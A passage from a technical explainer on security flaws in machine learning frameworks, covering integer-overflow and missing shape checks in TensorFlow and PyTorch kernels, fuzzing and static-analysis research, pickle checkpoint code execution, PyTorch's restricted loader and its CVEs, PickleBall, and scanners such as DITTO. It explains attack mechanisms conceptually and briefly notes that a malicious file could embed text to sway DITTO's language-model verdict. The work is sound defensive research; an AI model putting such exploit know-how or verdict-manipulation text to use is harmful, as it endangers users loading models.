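which is one more than the counter can hold. The remainder is zero, so the counter records an empty tensor. As float32 values, the elements would really fill 2^34 bytes, or 16 GiB. If a kernel used the counter to decide how much memory to allocate and then looped over the rows and columns separately, it would write its very first element outside the allocation.

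The code has to detect the overflow during the multiplication or use a wider type. Rejecting a count of zero is not enough, because with one more row the true count is 2^32 + 65,536 and the counter records 65,536, which looks reasonable. Even a 64-bit counter can overflow if an attacker chooses the dimensions freely, because the shape in a model file is just a few numbers and the file need not contain matching data.

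Signed integers overflow sooner than unsigned integers of the same width because half their range is reserved for negative values. Miggo's *CVE 2022 41887* illustrates a TensorFlow flaw with a 50,000 by 50,000 tensor, which has 2.5 billion elements. A signed 32-bit integer can only hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so on most machines the stored count would become −1,794,967,296. In TensorFlow, this led to wrong shape calculations and a crash. The developers fixed it by storing the dimensions in a wider integer type.

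The problem can also arise when two pieces of code store the same number in integers of different widths. For example, a count of 2^32 is correct in a 64-bit variable but becomes zero when code copies it into a 32-bit one. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes a flaw in which mismatched integer sizes led to out-of-bounds access, which TensorFlow fixed in versions 2.12.0 and 2.11.1. Copying between integer types can also change a number's sign. Cybersecurity Help describes a TensorFlow flaw in which a negative number became a huge positive one when the code was reserving memory.

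CIRCL's *cve-2022-23559* (2022) describes a flaw in TensorFlow Lite's code for embedding lookups. The code multiplied several sizes that came from the user, and a malicious model could make the product overflow. In some cases the operator would then read or write outside its memory.

### CPU, GPU and compiled versions of one operator

The CPU and GPU kernels of the same operator can be missing different checks. TensorFlow's developers found one group of flaws while working to make GPU operators deterministic, so that repeated runs give identical results. CIRCL's *CVE 2021 41206* reports that several operators did not validate the shapes of their arguments. The effects ranged from crashes to reads and writes in heap memory, which programs allocate as they run.

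Some bugs can be triggered only on particular hardware. Yang and colleagues describe one that needs a distributed GPU system, in PyTorch code that lets several GPU processes signal each other through a shared buffer. The number of available channels should be the buffer size divided by 4 × W, where W is the number of processes and 4 is the size of an entry in bytes. The programmer left out the parentheses, so the code divided by 4 and then multiplied by W. The result was W² times too large, or 64 times with eight processes, so the bounds check would have accepted channels far beyond the real limit.

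Another of their examples, from the CPU code for 3D average pooling, would probably never crash. To find the gradients for a sample in the batch, the code has to skip all the earlier samples, each of which has depth × height × width × channels elements. The code left out the depth, so the position it calculated was too low but still inside the tensor, and the operator silently read another sample's gradients.

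Comparing an operator's results on CPU and GPU can miss many such errors. The TransFuzz tool in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, and this comparison could not have detected 96% of them. One likely reason is that both devices give the same wrong answer when the error is in code they share. About three quarters of the bugs had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

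Model compilers add another version of many operators. A compiler such as TensorFlow's XLA translates a graph into faster code for a specific device, often merging several operators into one. The compiled version may lack a check that the ordinary kernel has. GitLab's *TensorFlow has segfault in array_ops.upper_bound* also covers a crash in ParallelConcat under XLA, which occurred because the code did not check that a shape argument had at least one dimension. Bincount and TensorListSplit also crashed under XLA, and TensorFlow has fixed all three bugs. A test suite that runs only the ordinary kernels would miss flaws like these.

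Compilers and optimizers also process the graph before any operator runs, so a malicious graph can do damage at that stage. A function in Grappler, TensorFlow's graph optimizer, wrote to an array at a given output number without checking that the output existed. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 3109* (2026) rates the resulting out-of-bounds write 8.8 out of 10. However, an attacker would normally have to supply the graph, and a stranger's graph is already outside TensorFlow's trust boundary.

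### Proving that a crash is reachable from Python

A kernel crash may be impossible to trigger in practice if an earlier layer rejects the arguments that cause it. When a bug report contains only C++ code, the framework's developers have to work out whether the crash can be triggered. IvySyn, a tool by Christou and colleagues, automates this work by starting with the kernels and moving up through the layers that call them.

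IvySyn finds the kernels in the framework's source code and wraps each one in fuzzing code. It then runs the framework's own test suite. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the wrapper calls that kernel repeatedly with altered arguments. By then, the test has already put the surrounding program in a valid state. The C++ signature gives the type of every argument, so the fuzzer doesn't make calls that a type check would reject.

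If a kernel crashes, IvySyn looks up the binding that leads to it, converts the recorded arguments into Python values and writes a short Python program, which it runs to see whether the crash happens again. It fuzzed 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow and PyTorch, found crashes in 184 and reproduced 135 of those from Python. As a result, the framework developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and 39 received CVEs. Christou is the Brown University researcher credited in many of TensorFlow's 2022 advisories.

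In 31 of the 49 failures, all in PyTorch, the kernel had no Python binding. Most of the others involved TensorFlow kernels that were deprecated or not exposed to Python, or lists that IvySyn could not construct. The researchers do not attribute any of the failures to a binding check that rejected the bad arguments. But the generated programs call the bindings directly, so the experiment does not measure how many crashes the ordinary Python functions would have prevented.

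Type information helped the fuzzers find more crashes. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found 80 crashes. Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, found 47 when it chose the argument types itself and 64 when the researchers supplied them.

### Searching the code without running it

Static analysis tools check source code for mistakes without running it, so they need neither a GPU nor carefully chosen arguments. General-purpose tools do very badly on these frameworks. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues tested five such tools on 410 known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Mlpack. For each vulnerability, they ran the tools on the code from before the fix and checked by hand whether any warning matched the flaw.

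The five tools together found five of the 410 cases, or about 1.2%. (Counts elsewhere in the paper differ by one.) Flawfinder and RATS, which mainly search for calls to risky C functions, made all the detections. The Clang static analyzer, a much more sophisticated tool, produced 270 warnings, none of which matched. The paper cites earlier work in which similar tools found between 20% and 53% of the bugs in conventional programs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 410 cases include logic and performance defects and only security warnings were turned on, but the gap is still very large.

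The tools miss these flaws mainly because the dangerous line usually looks normal. In one TensorFlow example, the code takes the second dimension of one tensor and the third dimension of another, and comments beside those lines state the assumption that these dimensions exist. To detect the flaw, a tool would have to trace both tensors back to the user's call and determine that no code along the way had checked their ranks. It would also have to interpret macros specific to TensorFlow, such as CHECK. Integer overflow was the most common type of flaw in the collection, with 86 cases, and the tools found almost none of them.

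Language models have made this approach more promising. Yang and colleagues built PHOENIX, which uses GPT-5.4 to trace how a tensor's shape, data type and other properties pass between Python, C++ and GPU code. It starts from 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general kinds of software weakness, and retrieves the relevant functions from PyTorch's source code. It then describes each handover between layers in a structured form and uses the model to check whether the receiving code relies on something that the sending code does not guarantee.

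PHOENIX raised 36 alarms on PyTorch, and 31 were real bugs. The Clang analyzer raised 218 alarms on the same framework without finding a real bug, and Bandit, a security checker for Python, found one bug in 172 alarms. PyTorch's developers have confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs PHOENIX found and merged 20 patches. Nine of the 31 bugs were in CPU code, seven in code for Nvidia GPUs, two in code for Apple's GPUs and 13 in other components. Some of the bugs, such as inefficient algorithms and faulty diagnostic information, don't affect security.

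PHOENIX also complements fuzzing. Two fuzzers based on language models found 20 PyTorch bugs between them, and only one of those was among the 31 that PHOENIX found. Without the step that retrieves real source code, 26 of PHOENIX's 43 alarms were false, so much of its accuracy comes from giving the model real code to work from.

### How serious these flaws are

Most flaws that fuzzers find can only crash a process. Of the 135 crashes that Christou and colleagues could reproduce from Python, 76 were deliberate aborts or arithmetic errors such as division by zero. Another 28 involved null pointers, which crash a program without giving an attacker useful access to memory. Four were in GPU code that AddressSanitizer could not analyze. The remaining 27, or 20%, might let an attacker read or write memory, but the researchers did not build working attacks to confirm this.

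Only eight of TensorFlow's 86 reproducible crashes were in the dangerous group, compared with 19 of PyTorch's 49. TensorFlow aborted on failed checks in 56 cases and PyTorch in none. Those aborts account for 22 of IvySyn's 39 CVEs.

An attacker also has to get the bad arguments to the operator. Entries in vulnerability databases are often written as if the attacker can already do this. Cybersecurity Help, for example, says a remote attacker can cause a division by zero in TensorFlow by calling the affected operation, which is true only if an application lets strangers call it. A visitor to the photo service controls only the pixel values, so they cannot supply mismatched shapes, wrong ranks or bad settings.

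The 107 records with extreme values inside a tensor are a poor estimate of how many flaws a visitor to such a service could reach. The visitor does supply values, such as pixels, but TensorFlow kernels also receive many of their settings as tensors, so the extreme value in a record can instead be a size, an index or a list of dimensions.

Other services give outsiders more control. The length of a text or a recording may determine a tensor's shape, and a recommendation service may use product numbers from a request as indices into a table. Memory errors that such input can trigger are the most likely to meet TensorFlow's criterion of being exploitable through a benign production model.

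An attacker who writes the model could exploit almost any of the flaws in this section, but does not need them if the model's format already allows code to run.

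## Pickle checkpoints and the loaders that restrict them

Pickle is the best-known model format that allows code to run, and PyTorch's `torch.save` uses it by default. A pickle file is a program for a small virtual machine that comes with Python. The machine carries out the file's instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing objects at the top (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). When the program ends, the machine returns the top object to Python.

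### How the pickle machine rebuilds an object

Most pickle instructions only do bookkeeping, such as putting a number or a piece of text on the stack. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-sensitive instructions into three groups. Import instructions look up a Python class or function by name. Invoke instructions create an object from a class or call a function. Alter instructions change an existing object, for example by adding an entry to a dictionary.

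Kellas and colleagues give the example of a small library with a `Model` class, whose `weights` attribute holds a tensor. The library's `Tensor` class has a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When Python saves a tensor, it calls this method and writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. Here the function is `read_weights_to_tensor`, and its only argument is the name of a file of numbers, say `layer1.bin`. Loading the saved model then goes roughly as follows:

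| Step | Instruction | Stack afterward, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import the class `Model` | the class |
| 2 | Add an empty list of arguments | the class, no arguments |
| 3 | Create an object from the class | a bare model |
| 4 | Add an empty dictionary and the text "weights" | bare model, dictionary, "weights" |
| 5 | Import the function `read_weights_to_tensor` | bare model, dictionary, "weights", the function |
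| 6 | Add the argument "layer1.bin" | bare model, dictionary, "weights", the function, "layer1.bin" |
| 7 | Call the function with that argument | bare model, dictionary, "weights", a tensor |
| 8 | Store the tensor in the dictionary under "weights" | bare model, dictionary with one entry |
| 9 | Copy the dictionary's entries into the model's attributes | the finished model |
| 10 | Stop and return the top item | empty |

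Steps 1 and 5 import, steps 3 and 7 invoke, and step 8 alters. Step 9 sets the model's attributes, but if the class has its own method for restoring an object's state, the machine calls that method instead. Step 3 bypasses the class's ordinary constructor, so any checks in the constructor don't run.

The file contains only the name `read_weights_to_tensor`, and Python finds the code in the libraries on the machine that loads the file. An attacker therefore doesn't have to put a program in the file, because a standard Python installation already has many functions that are useful for an attack.

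### Why code execution is part of the format

In step 7, the machine calls whatever function is on the stack. The format doesn't require that function to be related to models or tensors. Instead of `read_weights_to_tensor`, a file can name a function from Python's standard library that runs system commands, and the machine would call it in the same way.

This is why developers can't patch the problem the way they would patch a missing shape check. A malicious pickle file can be well-formed, so stricter parsing wouldn't catch it. Removing the call instruction would stop the attack, but it would also stop step 7 from producing a tensor. Inspecting the loaded object is too late because the function has already run, and the file may still return a model that works normally. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, an announcement about `torch.load`, calls plain pickle loading "inherently unsafe" for this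 reason. Security researchers have warned about it publicly since at least 2011.

Like function calls, pickle instructions that alter objects are a danger. They can change an object that the file imported rather than created, so loading a model can affect parts of the Python process outside the model.

Researchers have found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. These models collect information about the victim's system, steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. Kellas and colleagues cite one study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, and they report that almost all malicious models on the hub use pickle.

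### What is inside a PyTorch checkpoint

PyTorch keeps most of a tensor's data out of the pickle program. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that `torch.save` has written a ZIP archive by default since version 1.6.0. In the archive, `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions, and a separate folder holds the raw numbers, with one file per storage. For the 3 by 4 float32 tensor in the first section, that folder would contain a 48-byte file, and `data.pkl` would contain instructions for rebuilding the tensor's description, including its shape (3, 4), its strides (4, 1) and a reference to the storage.

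The pickle instructions determine which part of a storage each tensor covers. If a developer saves a five-element slice of a tensor with 999 elements, PyTorch writes the whole storage, so anyone who receives the file also receives the other 994 values. Saving a copy of the slice avoids this.

PyTorch's developers recommend saving a state dict, a dictionary that maps names to tensors, rather than the model object. The state dict of a small normalization layer, for example, has five entries, including `weight`, `bias` and `running_mean`. Rebuilding a dictionary of tensors takes only a few functions, whatever the model does. A loader can therefore allow only those functions and still open many checkpoints.

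### How common pickle models are

Kellas and colleagues counted model formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. The number of these repositories grew from 2,296 at the first count to 16,661 at the last, in March 2025. By then, 44.9% of them contained at least one pickle model, judging by file extensions. This agrees with earlier estimates of 41% to 55%.

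Repositories with pickle models had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. Most of those downloads, 1.7 billion, came from repositories that also offered safetensors files, so many users may never have opened the pickle version. But more than 400 million came from repositories with only pickle models, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only in pickle format.

Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, again with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle models, 9,544 files in total. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file was in a repository with 7.2 million downloads a month.

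It would be wrong to conclude that pickle's share fell from 44.9% to 9.3%. The older study covers every popular repository that existed in March 2025, whatever its age, while the newer one leaves out everything created before July 2025. Old models stay online and people keep downloading them. Suppose all 16,661 repositories in the first study had remained popular and unchanged. Adding the 10,023 new ones would give

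(0.449 × 16,661 + 929) / (16,661 + 10,023) ≈ 32%,

so nearly a third of popular repositories could still contain pickle even though fewer than one in ten new ones do. The real share in 2026 is unknown, because neither study measured it.

The two studies also identified pickle files differently, but this probably matters less. Qin and colleagues started from 10,125 files with suspicious extensions. They accepted as pickle files the 8,859 for which Hugging Face's pickle scanner had results, then checked the rest themselves and excluded 580 that didn't need pickle and one they couldn't access. If the older study had a similar error rate, it would have overstated the number of pickle files by only about 6%. The newer figure is good evidence that people who publish new models mostly choose other formats, but it is little evidence of how many old pickle files people still load.

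### How weights_only restricts the machine

PyTorch's restricted loader keeps the pickle format but replaces the standard unpickler. Users could first request it in PyTorch 1.13, in November 2022, by setting `weights_only=True` when they call `torch.load`. It became the default in version 2.6, after warnings that began in version 2.4. The default applies only if the program hasn't chosen its own pickle module.

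The standard machine imports any class or function that the file names, while the restricted one looks up each name in a fixed list and imports nothing. According to the loader's source file, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the list includes the functions that rebuild tensors, the class for trainable parameters and two dictionary-like classes from Python's standard library. The example above would fail at step 1 because `Model` isn't on the list, but a state dict that stored the same weights in ordinary PyTorch tensors would load.

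When the loader rejects a name, the error message lists two ways to continue. The user can set `weights_only=False`, which removes the protection, or add the missing class or function to the allowlist, either permanently or for a single block of code. The message includes a warning to do either only if the user trusts what they are allowing.

Adding a function to the allowlist lets the loader call it with arguments from the file, and adding a class lets the loader create objects from it and set their state. Whoever adds a function therefore needs to consider what it could do with any arguments, not only those in the current file. PyTorch can list the names in a checkpoint that still need permission, but it does so without running the checkpoint's instructions, so it misses types created only during loading, such as some of NumPy's data types.

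For old checkpoints that contain a whole model object, PyTorch's documentation recommends `weights_only=False`, which turns off the restriction. That may be fine for a company's own archive, but the restriction matters when the checkpoint comes from a stranger. Administrators who can't edit every call to `torch.load` can set an environment variable that forces the restriction even where a program has explicitly turned it off.

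The developers also say that the restriction doesn't prevent denial of service, and that memory corruption during loading may still be possible, although they try to prevent it. A file that loads correctly can also cause memory errors later, which a restricted loader doesn't prevent. For instance, a program might combine a loaded tensor of positions and a loaded tensor of values into a sparse tensor. If a position lies outside the sparse tensor's dimensions, a later operator may read or write out of bounds.

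### Three flaws in PyTorch's loaders

An allowlist protects users only if every file has to go through it, and CVE-2025-32434 arose because PyTorch let one kind of file bypass it. In a comment on the bug report by Hanwate (2025), *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, Alexander Lent explains that PyTorch still accepted an old checkpoint format based on tar archives, which its code could load only without restrictions. PyTorch loaded these files even when the user set `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6.0 added a check that prevents this.

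The flaw affected users who had turned on the recommended setting. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) that people used the setting because they knew plain loading was dangerous. Versions up to and including 2.5.1 were vulnerable, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, where the allowlist worked but the loader didn't check enough of what came with the permitted names. OSV lists two missing checks. First, the loader didn't verify that the instruction in step 8, which stores an entry in a dictionary, was being used on a dictionary. Using it on other types could corrupt memory.

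The second missing check concerned size. A checkpoint declares how many elements a storage has, and the archive separately contains the data, but the loader didn't make sure that the two agreed. The first section gave a rule for when a tensor stays inside its storage:

o + Σ (n_k − 1) · s_k ≤ N − 1.

That rule works only if N, the number of elements in the storage, is correct. The 3 by 4 tensor needs N to be at least 12. If the file declares 12 elements but the archive contains data for only 10, the comparison succeeds and the last two elements lie beyond the end of the data. PyTorch fixed both problems in version 2.10.0.

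The third flaw, CVE-2026-4538, is in the loader for pt2, PyTorch's archive format for exported models, rather than in `weights_only`. According to PyTorch's documentation, a pt2 archive can hold weights, constants, custom objects, sample inputs and compiled GPU code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes unsafe deserialization in the "pt2 Loading Handler" that an attacker can exploit locally, and notes that an exploit is public. The public record doesn't identify the faulty function.

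CVE-2026-4538 appears to be still unfixed. Somebody proposed a fix to PyTorch, but the developers neither merged it nor publicly acknowledged the problem, according to *CVE-2026-4538* by the cloud security company Wiz. OSV lists every version up to 2.10.0 as affected and lists no fixed version. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4538*, which uses data from 30 October 2026, also lists no fixed version and reports no evidence of attacks. On 4 December 2026, Debian still listed its newest PyTorch package as vulnerable. That package contains version 2.14.1, according to Debian's page on CVE-2026-24747. Debian's listing may be out of date, so it doesn't prove that an attack would work on 2.14.1.

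People disagree about how much the pt2 flaw matters. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-4538* (2026) lists severity scores of 1.9, 5.3 and 7.8 for it, and Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* calls it a minor issue. The developers of one project that uses PyTorch decided to ignore the warning, reasoning that the flaw matters only to programs that load pt2 files from their users. PyTorch's developers may not consider it a vulnerability, since their policy treats an untrusted model as a program, but they haven't said so.

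Besides the pt2 flaw, Debian's list includes eight more PyTorch CVEs from 2026, all unfixed in every Debian release. Four concern deserialization in other functions, including one that fetches weights from a web address and one that reads distributed checkpoints. The other four concern pt2 files and packages of compiled models. Developers can't assume that every PyTorch function that opens a file is restricted by default, as `torch.load` now is.

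Fixes also take time to reach users. Of Debian's older releases, bookworm contains PyTorch 1.13.1 and trixie contains 2.6.0. Both versions still have the memory corruption flaw in the restricted loader, which Debian classes as minor despite its high severity score. Bookworm's version also has the tar flaw, so `weights_only=True` doesn't reliably prevent code execution there.

### What the restriction costs users

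Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restricted loader would reject popular models. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle models, and used a program to list the classes and functions that each model would import. They dropped 74 repositories that they couldn't download or analyze. Of the remaining 1,426, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would reject under its default list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

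The models needed 36 classes and functions that weren't on the allowlist, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. The problem therefore comes mostly from ordinary software that stores more than tensors, and it is one reason some libraries switch the restriction off for their users.

In a second test, the researchers loaded 252 benign models from 16 libraries, and the restricted loader rejected 95 of them, or 37.7%. This rate is much higher than 15.4% because the researchers looked for libraries with their own model classes, and one object-detection library supplied 51 of the 252 models. The loader rejected every model from four libraries and none from the other 12, so whether the restriction is a nuisance depends almost entirely on which library a person uses.

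### PickleBall, a separate list for each library

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single list with one for each kind of model. Users normally know which library a model belongs to from the loading instructions in its documentation. The library's source code shows what its models are made of, so PickleBall can work out in advance which classes and functions a benign file should need, without the code that trained and saved the model.

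PickleBall's analysis starts with the library's model class. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that this method returns and examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of all its attributes. The analysis continues until there are no new classes to examine.

In the earlier example, `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits the class and moves on to the type of its `weights` attribute. That type, `Tensor`, does have the method, so PickleBall permits `read_weights_to_tensor`. The finished policy lets the file import the two names it needs, but call only `read_weights_to_tensor`. This limits the damage if the analysis permits too many classes, because the file can create objects from those classes but cannot call everything it imports.

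The analysis can also fail to permit imports that a legitimate model contains, because Python lets a program add attributes to an object at any time. When a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall therefore substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something later uses it. Many models contain leftover training records, such as paths to output files, that aren't used to make predictions, so these models still work with placeholders in them.

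The researchers counted a load as successful only if the model also gave the same result on a test input as it did after ordinary loading. The table compares the two loaders.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by `weights_only` | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
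| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were in the two YOLO libraries, where models use inconsistent names for the same class. For example, a policy might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the file uses the name `models.common.Conv`. This looks solvable with more engineering. The two MeloTTS models failed because they load a second pickle file while making a prediction, and PickleBall's policy didn't cover that file.

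PickleBall also stopped all 84 models in the malicious set, but so did `weights_only`, so the experiment shows that PickleBall is more compatible, not that it is safer. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84, ran it in a sandbox and found it harmless. Each loader therefore stopped 83 attacks and raised one extra false alarm.

A perfect score against these 84 files is also limited evidence of PickleBall's security, because none of them was an attempt to get past it. Scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers wrote the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall's policies also permit far more than the models need. For most libraries, the model files import between three and five names, while the policy allows more than 750. The policy lets a file call only 61 to 64 names, but an attacker might still find a harmful combination. Kellas and colleagues know of no such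 attack and leave the question open.

PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to analyze a library, and the analysis has to run again only when the library changes. Five of the 16 libraries first needed manual edits of up to about 100 lines. Loading a model takes a median of 1.75% longer than with a version of the pickle machine written in Python. The paper does not compare PickleBall with the faster C version, so the slowdown against that version could be larger.

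### How well scanners detect malicious files

A scanner examines a pickle file before anyone loads it and reports whether it looks dangerous. Most scanners compare the names in the file with a list. ModelScan has a list of dangerous names, Fickling has a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both.

The DITTO study includes a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, with these results:

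| Scanner | Files it could read, out of 1,051 | False alarms | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates count only the files that each scanner could read, which makes some scanners look more accurate than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious files, and its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it read about 83 of the 92 and gave no verdict on the other nine. A user who loaded every file that ModelScan didn't flag would therefore have loaded 16 malicious files, or about 17%. One reason for such gaps is that a scanner can read a file differently from the framework and so fail to examine something that the framework will load.

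False alarms matter more in practice than in the benchmark, because malicious files are rarer in practice than the benchmark's almost one in eleven. If a company checks 10,000 pickle files and ten are malicious, a false-alarm rate of 28.7% would give it about 2,870 false warnings to review along with the ten real ones. A rate of 0.7% would reduce the false warnings to about 70. Fickling's default list permits only a few basic Python types, so it warns about nearly every model, and its warnings barely help distinguish malicious files from safe ones.

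Hugging Face's own labels have the same problem. Of the 8,859 files with scan results, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches a named attribute of an object. An attacker could also use `getattr`, so its presence alone doesn't show whether a file is dangerous.

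DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, checks how a file uses each name. It finds the pickle data with the framework's own loader, so the scanner and the framework don't read the file differently. It then emulates the pickle machine step by step, recording sensitive operations without executing them. It keeps only the recorded steps that lead to something outside PyTorch's `weights_only` list, which shortens the text by 89% on average. A language model then classifies the file by whether the remaining steps only rebuild a model. For one YOLO model, it classified `getattr` as only fetching the method that runs the detection layer.

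Shortening the record improves accuracy as well as speed. With the whole record, the language model produced 50 false alarms instead of seven and could not finish eight files. Even with the shorter record, DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with roughly 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

The results also depend heavily on the language model. The figures in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO classified every file correctly, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that run a harmless command. Three runs with DeepSeek produced 20 false alarms in total, and in seven of them the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning.

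A language model also gives attackers a new target, because a malicious file can contain text meant to influence the verdict. DITTO still caught the attack in a preliminary test of this, but one test can't show how it would do against an attacker who tried many variations. The researchers built the benchmark while designing the scanner, and two of its attacks are their own, so an independent set of files would be a fairer test.

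Kellas and colleagues tested another approach, ModelTracer, which loads a model file and monitors what the file does. It raised no false alarms on their 252 benign models but missed 40 of the 84 in the malicious set, partly because it ignores files that only read or write data on disk. It also has to run a suspicious file to examine it, so it is safe to use only in isolation.

If a scanner misses an attack and the user then loads the file without restrictions, the attacker's code runs, whereas a restricted loader that doesn't recognize a name only inconveniences the user with an error. Scanners are therefore most useful for files that a restricted loader has already rejected, where a record of how the file uses each name can help a person decide whether to permit it.

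## Formats that store a whole model as a graph or configuration

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding a model. Keras archives, older HDF5 files, TensorFlow SavedModels and ONNX files hold a description of the model, either a list of layers with their settings or a graph of operators. TorchScript, an older PyTorch format, is between the two because it stores the description as source code in its own small language. A loader turns the description into working objects, so the risk depends on which names the loader accepts and what it does with them.

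### From a configuration file to a running model

A Keras archive has three main parts, according to TensorFlow's *Save, serialize, and export models*. `config.json` describes the architecture, a second file holds the weights, and a third records details such as the Keras version. The weights file uses HDF5, a general format that arranges numerical arrays in named groups, like files in folders.

Take a model with a single dense layer that has four inputs and three outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the layer has 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 parameters, which take up 60 bytes as float32 values. Loading it goes roughly like this:

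1. The loader reads an entry in `config.json` that gives a module (`keras.layers`), a class name (`Dense`) and the layer's settings.
2. It imports the module and looks up the class.
3. It passes the settings to the class, which creates the layer.
4. It connects the layer to the rest of the model by calling it on a placeholder that has a shape but no values.
5. It opens the weights file and copies the 15 numbers into the layer.

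Steps 2 to 4 run Python code that the JSON text selects, although JSON itself cannot execute anything. If the loader accepted any module and any name in step 2, the file's author could choose from almost every function installed on the machine, as with pickle. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the way Keras processes its JSON effectively makes the format code-based.

A Lambda layer's entry holds its compiled Python code as text, which the loader decodes and wraps in a function. Because of step 4, that function can run during loading, before the application makes any predictions.

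Keras's older HDF5 format (`.h5`) stores the architecture, weights and training configuration in one file. Keras processes these files in much the same steps, but with separate, older code. The table compares the formats.

| Format | What the loader looks up | What can happen at loading | What happens only at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras archive | Python classes and functions | Imports, object creation, layer code on placeholders | Layer code on real data |
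| Older HDF5 file | The same, through older code | The same | The same |
| SavedModel | TensorFlow operators | Rebuilding the graph, restoring variables, running initialization operators | The rest of the graph, including operators that use files or the network |
| TorchScript | PyTorch operators and functions in the archive | Compiling the code, running methods that restore objects | The rest of the archive's code |
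| ONNX | Operators in the runtime's own table | Reading external data files, optimizing the graph | The operators, including custom ones |

### SavedModel graphs that use files and the network

When Keras 2 saves a model as a SavedModel, it can record the TensorFlow operations that each layer performs, including custom ones, and store them in the graph, as Keras' *Whole model saving & loading* explains. Users can then load the model without the original class definitions and without running any Python code from the model's author.

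The graph can still use TensorFlow's file and network operators, which exist for tasks such as loading vocabularies or distributing work. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 whose effects persist in a saved model, and used language models to sort them by capability. They used 20 of these functions to build four demonstration attacks, which leaked a file, exposed the victim's IP address, ran arbitrary code and gave the attacker shell access.

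Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the ModelScan scanner detected none of the four. Each graph was valid and its operators worked as intended, so there was no foreign Python code for a scanner to find and no missing check to add. Removing the file and network operators would break legitimate models, which gives TensorFlow's developers a practical reason for their position that models are programs. The figure of 1,083 is a poor measure of the danger because it counts all functions that can persist in a model, whether or not they are useful to an attacker.

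These attacks happen at inference, so loading a model without seeing anything unusual does not show that it is safe to put into service.

### TorchScript and ONNX

TorchScript lets an application run a PyTorch model without Python, for example inside a C++ program. The developer either compiles the model's source code, which must use only a subset of Python, or runs the model on a sample input while PyTorch records the operators. The saved archive contains the resulting code and the tensors.

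When PyTorch loads the archive, it compiles this code for its own interpreter, so the code cannot simply import a module from Python's standard library. The code can still loop, branch and call PyTorch's operators, and a class in the archive can define a method that the loader runs to restore an object. PyTorch's developers now recommend a newer export system, whose pt2 archives have also had deserialization flaws.

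ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange format, is for moving models between frameworks. A conversion tool reduces the model to a graph and its parameters, without the original classes or custom code. Each node in the graph names an operator, which the runtime looks up in its own table. If the name isn't there, loading fails, because the runtime has no general way to import code by name. The lookup resembles step 2 in Keras but can only return operators already in the table.

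This is why the developers of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, call ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing their models, as Digregorio and colleagues report. But many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, and the developers recommend it only for inference. The runtime's operators are native code, so an attacker can still use a malicious graph to exploit a missing shape check in one of them.

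An application can extend the table by registering a library of custom operators. The model file contains only the operators' names and settings, but the library contains compiled code that runs with the application's privileges. Installing a library from the same untrusted source as the model therefore removes most of the benefit of the restricted format. Even a trusted library needs to check its arguments, because the model's author chooses many of them.

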